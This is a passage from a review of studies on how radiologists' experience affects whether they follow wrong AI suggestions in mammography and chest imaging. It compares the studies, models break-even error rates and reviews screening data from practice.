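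The cancers that the second readers dismissed are the best test of prejudice against the AI. They rejected 13 correct marks on cancers, and all 13 came from the AI. This is unlikely to be chance, because the human first readers had marked about as many cancers. But the screen identified the source as the AI in only seven of these cases, and in the other six the second reader had no information about the source. The pattern was almost as strong without the label, so the label can't explain it. The researchers point instead to small or subtle tumours, boxes that were too large or too small, and the distraction of the AI's false alarms.

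## Why the results on experience differ and what they imply for everyday reading

Most experiments that found experience gave some protection against wrong advice included beginners and scored the cases with wrong advice separately. The studies that found no effect compared radiologists who were mostly past the beginner stage, or used a score that could hide a difference. How much any protection matters in a clinic depends on how often the computer is wrong, and in screening it is wrong far less often than in these experiments.

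### The studies side by side

The table lists the main experiments that reported a result by experience or skill, oldest first. It also includes the Nottingham study, in which every reader was experienced.

| Study | Readers | Measure of experience | Wrong suggestions | Size of the errors | Source of the advice | Unaided reading | Result by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) | 50 | Skill without CAD | 19 of 60 cancers without a correct mark | Cancer unmarked, or marked in the wrong place | Real CAD | Yes | The six most skilled recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult cancers |
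| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | 138 radiologists | Years in practice | 2 of 8 | Wrong diagnosis | Human experts, labelled as AI or human | No | Years did not predict who accepted wrong advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues (2023) | 27 | Length of experience | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | Wrong BI-RADS category | Simulated AI | No | Accuracy fell by 59.9, 56.5 and 36.8 points from least to most experienced |
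| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) | 92 | Mammograms per week, date of last reading | 8 of 30 | Six by one category, two by two | Simulated AI | No | No significant difference in average error |
| Yu and colleagues (2024) | 140 | Years, chest specialty, use of AI | About 18% were over 20 points off | Any size | Real AI | Yes | None predicted the average gain |
| Pesapane and colleagues (2026) | 6 | Low, medium, high | 60 of 200 altered | One category | Real AI, partly altered | Yes | Least experienced followed 41.7%, most experienced 30.0% |
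| *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) | 20 residents | Year of training | Half | 33 to 80 points of cancer risk | Simulated AI | No | Accuracy on the next step fell by 32 points early in training and by 1 later |
| Taib and colleagues (2026) | 10 | All experienced | 28 of 60 | Missed cancer or false alarm | Real AI | Yes | No beginners; sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on missed cancers |
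| Song and colleagues (2026) | 10 | Expertise | 24% or 73%, depending on the model | Wrong diagnosis | Real language models | Yes | Experts had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion |

### Years, volume and skill

How the studies measured experience does not explain why their results differ. In the Cologne study, readers with longer experience were less susceptible to incorrect AI suggestions. But years in practice were not predictive among the 140 chest X-ray readers, and did not predict who accepted wrong advice in the labelling experiment. The one study that measured experience by weekly volume also found no difference.

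Years in practice can also be a poor guide to skill. In a large American study of breast screening, general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and breast imaging specialists had 11 (Hall, 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). Yet before AI was introduced, the specialists found 4.47 cancers per 1,000 examinations and the generalists found 3.76 (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025, *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*). Grouping these radiologists by years of experience would have put many of the better readers in the junior group.

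The range of readers' skill at the particular task explains more of the difference in results. The Cologne and Ankara studies compared readers who had little experience of breast imaging with readers who had more. But the largest chest X-ray study recruited working radiologists, and the Milan study's six readers were all breast specialists.

Experience did not predict the chest X-ray readers' average gain from AI. It should have if those readers had differed as much as the Cologne groups did, because the Cologne beginners apparently gained much more from correct advice than the veterans. Most likely, going from beginner to competent reader matters a good deal, and further years add less.

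### Few readers, or few errors per reader

The evidence that experience protects against wrong AI suggestions is less certain because the groups were small, but small groups can't explain the null results, which come from the three largest studies in the table. Those studies had many readers, but they either gave each reader few wrong suggestions or used a measure that diluted the effect of those suggestions. The 138 radiologists in the labelling experiment made 276 readings with wrong advice, fewer than the 324 that 27 radiologists made in Cologne.

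The choice of score matters more in explaining why the results differ. Yu and colleagues and Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared averages, which can be similar across experience levels even if junior readers lose more accuracy when the AI is wrong.

Selective reporting could also have made experience look protective more often than it is. Several small studies of chest images recorded their readers' experience but did not report accuracy by experience group. If researchers are more likely to report a comparison when it shows a difference, the comparisons reported from small studies will be skewed towards finding one.

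### The size of the error

Experience seems to help most against large errors. Advanced residents in Ankara resisted nearly all of the badly wrong risk estimates they were shown, while senior radiologists in Milan still followed many suggestions that were off by one category. The tasks also differed, but a small error is easier to mistake for an ordinary difference of opinion than a large one.

None of these studies reports whether large errors widen the gap between junior and senior readers within one experiment. The size of an error also has no clear meaning when a computer misses a cancer and shows no mark, because the reader has nothing implausible to notice.

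### Trust-building and advice on request

The Cologne study began with ten correct suggestions, but accuracy can fall sharply without such a start. Two other experiments gave each physician eight chest X-rays and placed two wrong diagnoses at random among them. Accuracy was 64 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice in one experiment, and about 40 points lower in the other. The ten correct suggestions in Cologne may still have affected beginners more than veterans.

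Optional advice also explains little of the difference in results. The 92 radiologists had to click a button to see a suggestion, and a confident senior reader could have avoided being misled by never clicking. But participants opened the advice in most tasks, so their readings largely resembled those in experiments that showed it automatically. In Milan, showing the advice before or after the reader's own answer also made little difference.

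### More accurate to begin with

Experienced readers may simply be more accurate, with or without a computer, as the earlier estimates for the Cologne study suggest. To distinguish this from real resistance to bad advice, a study must have the same readers also work unaided, then compare how much accuracy each group loses when the advice is wrong. The Cologne study, the Ankara study and the two experiments with eight chest X-rays did not measure unaided accuracy. The study of 92 radiologists let readers skip the advice, but they mostly did so on easy cases. The Milan study's design could answer the question, but AuntMinnieEurope reports unaided accuracy only for all six readers combined, and with two readers per group the answer would be very uncertain. Yu and colleagues had unaided readings and enough radiologists, but tested only whether experience was related to the average effect of the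 AI. The Nottingham study had unaided readings but no beginners.

### The Cologne figures at other error rates

The Cologne team planted errors in 30 per cent of its test cases. If a share *e* of suggestions is wrong, a reader's average accuracy with advice is

(1 − *e*) × accuracy under correct advice + *e* × accuracy under wrong advice

If 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions are wrong, the inexperienced group's expected accuracy is 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or about 61.7 per cent. The very experienced group's is 0.7 × 82.3 + 0.3 × 45.5, or about 71.3 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for lower AI error rates, using the averages that Dratsch and colleagues published.

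| Share of suggestions wrong | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced | Gap between least and most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.7% | 64.4% | 71.3% | 9.5 points |
| 5% | 76.7% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 3.8 points |
| 1% | 79.1% | 80.7% | 81.9% | 2.8 points |

As AI errors become rarer, the three groups' average accuracy converges, because all three scored about 80 per cent when the advice was right. In a department with a very accurate AI, junior and senior readers would differ little in average accuracy, even though the juniors would do much worse on the few cases the AI got wrong.

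Whether the advice helped depends on each group's unaided accuracy, which the experiment did not measure. Advice stops helping at the error rate where accuracy with it equals accuracy without it:

break-even error rate = (accuracy under correct advice − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy under correct advice − accuracy under wrong advice)

If a beginner would score 60 per cent alone, correct advice adds 19.7 points. Scores with correct and wrong advice differ by 59.9 points, so the beginner breaks even when the AI is wrong in about 33 per cent of cases (19.7 ÷ 59.9). At Cologne's error rate of 30 per cent, the beginner would gain 1.7 points. A veteran who would score 75 per cent alone breaks even at an error rate of about 20 per cent and would lose 3.7 points at Cologne's rate.

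| Assumed unaided accuracy | Break-even rate, inexperienced | Break-even rate, very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 60% | 33% | 61% |
| 70% | 16% | 33% |
| 80% | None: even correct advice doesn't help | 6% |

At any given unaided accuracy, very experienced readers can tolerate more computer errors than beginners, because they followed wrong advice less often. But they are presumably also more accurate alone, so the realistic comparison is between a beginner near the top of the table and a very experienced reader near the bottom. In that comparison, as the computer's error rate rises, it starts to reduce the experienced reader's accuracy first, because beginners copy more of its mistakes but also have more of their own for it to correct.

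In the simple model applied earlier to the Cologne figures, each answer a reader adopts from the computer replaces one of their own, so the advice helps whenever the computer errs less often than the reader does alone. By the model's estimates, the advice would stop helping the three Cologne groups at computer error rates of 51, 43 and 28 per cent. Readers who spot some of the computer's errors do better than the model predicts, and those who accept its errors more readily than its correct answers do worse.

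### Who gains from correct advice

Evidence from practice also suggests that less specialised readers gain most. McCabe and colleagues, whose full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, compared screening before and after five American practices introduced an AI workflow. Their study covered 577,742 mammograms that 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists read at 109 sites.

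| | General radiologists | Breast imaging specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, before AI | 3.76 | 4.47 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | 4.99 | 4.76 |
| Recall rate | rose from 9.06% to 10.40% | no figures in the published summaries |
| Recalled women who had cancer | rose from 3.38% to 3.89% | no significant change |

With AI, the generalists' detection rate was not significantly different from the specialists'. For every 1,000 women, the generalists found about one more cancer and recalled about 13 more women than they did without AI. The specialists' detection rate also rose, but the increase could be due to chance.

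The software marked lesions and rated how suspicious they were, and a "Safeguard Review" sent any examination that the AI flagged as suspicious but the radiologist had not recalled to a breast imaging expert. A specialist may therefore have caught some of the extra cancers credited to the generalists, after the generalist had disagreed with the AI. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), an announcement from the manufacturer DeepHealth, presents the result as AI supporting general radiologists, but doesn't separate the cancers that generalists found with the AI's advice from those that the expert review added.

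The AI period also ran from August to December 2022 and the comparison period from September 2021 to May 2022, so other changes over time could have contributed to the rise in detection. The lead researcher works for DeepHealth. Most important for the question of wrong advice, the researchers had no data on missed cancers. If the AI reassured some radiologists about cancers they would otherwise have caught, those misses would not appear in the results. The rise in detection does show that the gains exceeded any such losses among cancers found at screening.

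Reader studies of other cancers provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies that used chest X-rays, CT or MRI. In 13 of them, the reviewers could group individual readers by experience.

| Experience | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
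|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 62% | 77% | 88% | 91% |
| 5 to 9 years | 63% | 77% | 79% | 89% |
| 10 years or more | 77% | 85% | 88% | 93% |

Sensitivity rose by 15 points in the least experienced group and by 8 in the most experienced, but the confidence intervals overlap, and in many of the studies an experience group had only one reader. In one of the larger studies, with 18 readers of chest X-rays, those with under five years' experience reached about the same sensitivity as those with ten or more.

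These are net gains, since a real AI produced the advice and some of it was wrong. They suggest that these systems' errors were too rare, or too easy to spot, to cancel the help that juniors received, but they don't show how juniors did when the AI was wrong. The Turkish study of 231 emergency physicians measured only gains, because every AI output was correct. When physicians had first seen no air around the lung in a subtle case, the correct alert led them to order a CT 62 per cent of the time (*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*), so more than a third of those misses went uncorrected.

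Specialists can also benefit from AI. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of more than 100,000 three-dimensional mammograms in which more cancers were found with AI than by unaided breast radiologists.

Pesapane compares the American and Nottingham studies because *Radiology* published them a week apart, and argues that the human reader explains their differing results. The mix of cases is a simpler explanation. The Nottingham study isolated the cancers that the AI missed, while the American study averaged over all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong, so the same radiologists could produce both results.

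### How often a screening AI is wrong

Real error rates are much lower than planted ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five English-style NHS screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1 per cent and its specificity 94.3 per cent, against 43.7 and 95.2 per cent for the first human reader. (These sensitivities are low because they count cancers that appeared up to three years later, many of which nobody could have seen.)

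The published detection rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women over that period. The AI would miss about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 56 of the 983 healthy women, so about 6 per cent of its assessments would be wrong. Missed cancers would make up only 0.8 per cent of all its assessments, compared with 23 per cent of the cases in the Nottingham set.

A wrong "all clear" from the AI also does harm only if the reader would have caught the cancer without the AI. The software used in the Swedish MASAI trial correctly classifies most cancers found at screening, but only about half of those that surface between screenings, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Its misses are therefore concentrated among cancers that human readers also tend to miss.

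A rough calculation shows how the gains and losses could balance. In the British data, the AI found about 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women than the first reader. If we assume that the reader finds 2 cancers per 1,000 that the AI misses, the AI must find about 3.8 that the reader misses. When the AI missed a cancer that the Nottingham readers would have recalled alone, they failed to recall it about 45 per cent of the time. At that rate, the reader would lose 0.9 cancers per 1,000, and would have to accept the AI's warning on about 24 per cent of its 3.8 extra cancers to make up for that loss.

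That threshold is lower than it may appear, but readers do not always exceed it by much. Among 124 women whose cancers surfaced only later, the British arbitration panels upheld a flag for 31, or 25 per cent. The threshold is also higher for an AI with a smaller advantage. In a Dutch comparison, the AI found about as many cancers that radiologists had missed as it missed among those they had recalled (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Readers there would have to accept its flags for about 45 per cent of the extra cancers it found.

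### Rare errors and vigilance

The rarity of cancer affects how readers behave as well as how often they face an error. In the British data, fewer than 1 in 100 women whom the AI cleared had cancer, so readers are usually right to trust a clear result. In the Nottingham set, 14 of the 20 cases that the AI cleared were cancers. Readers who trusted clear results there, as is sensible in ordinary screening, would have been badly misled, much as the British CAD readers were in 2004.

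But everyday work could also make the habit stronger. Cancers are rare, and people who search for rare targets tend to miss more of them. The AI's misses are rarer still, and feedback comes late. A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year with this AI would see about 40 cancers that it missed, counting those that surfaced within 39 months. After months of reliable advice, an experienced reader might check an all-clear from the AI less carefully than readers did in an experiment where 3 in 10 suggestions were wrong.

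Enriched sets may therefore overstate how often wrong advice does harm and understate how likely each error is to mislead. If the very experienced readers in the Cologne study had scored only 19.8 per cent under wrong advice, as the beginners did, their average accuracy with the AI wrong in 5 per cent of cases would have fallen from 80.5 to 79.2 per cent. Even this small drop in a department's overall accuracy would matter greatly to the women whose cancers the AI missed.

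False alarms are the more common error in practice. A 2025 Diagnostic Imaging report quotes a team warning that recall rates would rise markedly if radiologists felt compelled to recall every examination an AI rated as intermediate risk. The beginners in the Cologne study, who were the most inclined to follow suggestions that were too high, would be the most likely to do this.

### What data from practice show

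The MASAI trial is the best test so far because it counted the cancers found between screenings, where many of the harms from false reassurance should appear. Most mammograms in the AI group were read by only one radiologist, so fewer people checked the AI's negative results than in ordinary double reading. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which rules out a large increase but not a modest one. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

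Other programmes show smaller effects. In Korean screening, radiologists' detection rate was 5.01 per 1,000 without AI and 5.70 with it, and the recall rate did not change significantly (*Artificial intelligence–driven multimodal fusion for precision diagnosis and personalized management*). *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with just over a million examinations. Screening with AI found about as many cancers as two human readers (ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07) and recalled about as many women. These averages make a large net harm unlikely, but they can hide cancers that readers missed because of the AI if the AI found others.

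Early results call for caution because they came from older software. American practices adopted CAD widely, but Pesapane recalls that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. In the British test of Google's AI, researchers installed the system at 12 sites and found that the images there differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibrating. A system's error rate at one hospital may therefore not hold at another, and the break-even calculation depends on the local rate.

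Only the American evaluation compared groups of readers, and it had no data on missed cancers. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) also describes direct evidence on many such biases in breast imaging as limited. A trial like MASAI could supply the missing comparison by reporting the cancers found between screenings for each group of readers. Because these cancers occur in fewer than two per 1,000 women, each group would need to read a very large number of mammograms.

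Regular use of AI may also change how accurately radiologists read without it, which the calculation depends on. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison in another specialty. If the unaided accuracy of mammogram readers fell in a similar way, they would gain more from correct advice but be less able to catch the AI's mistakes.
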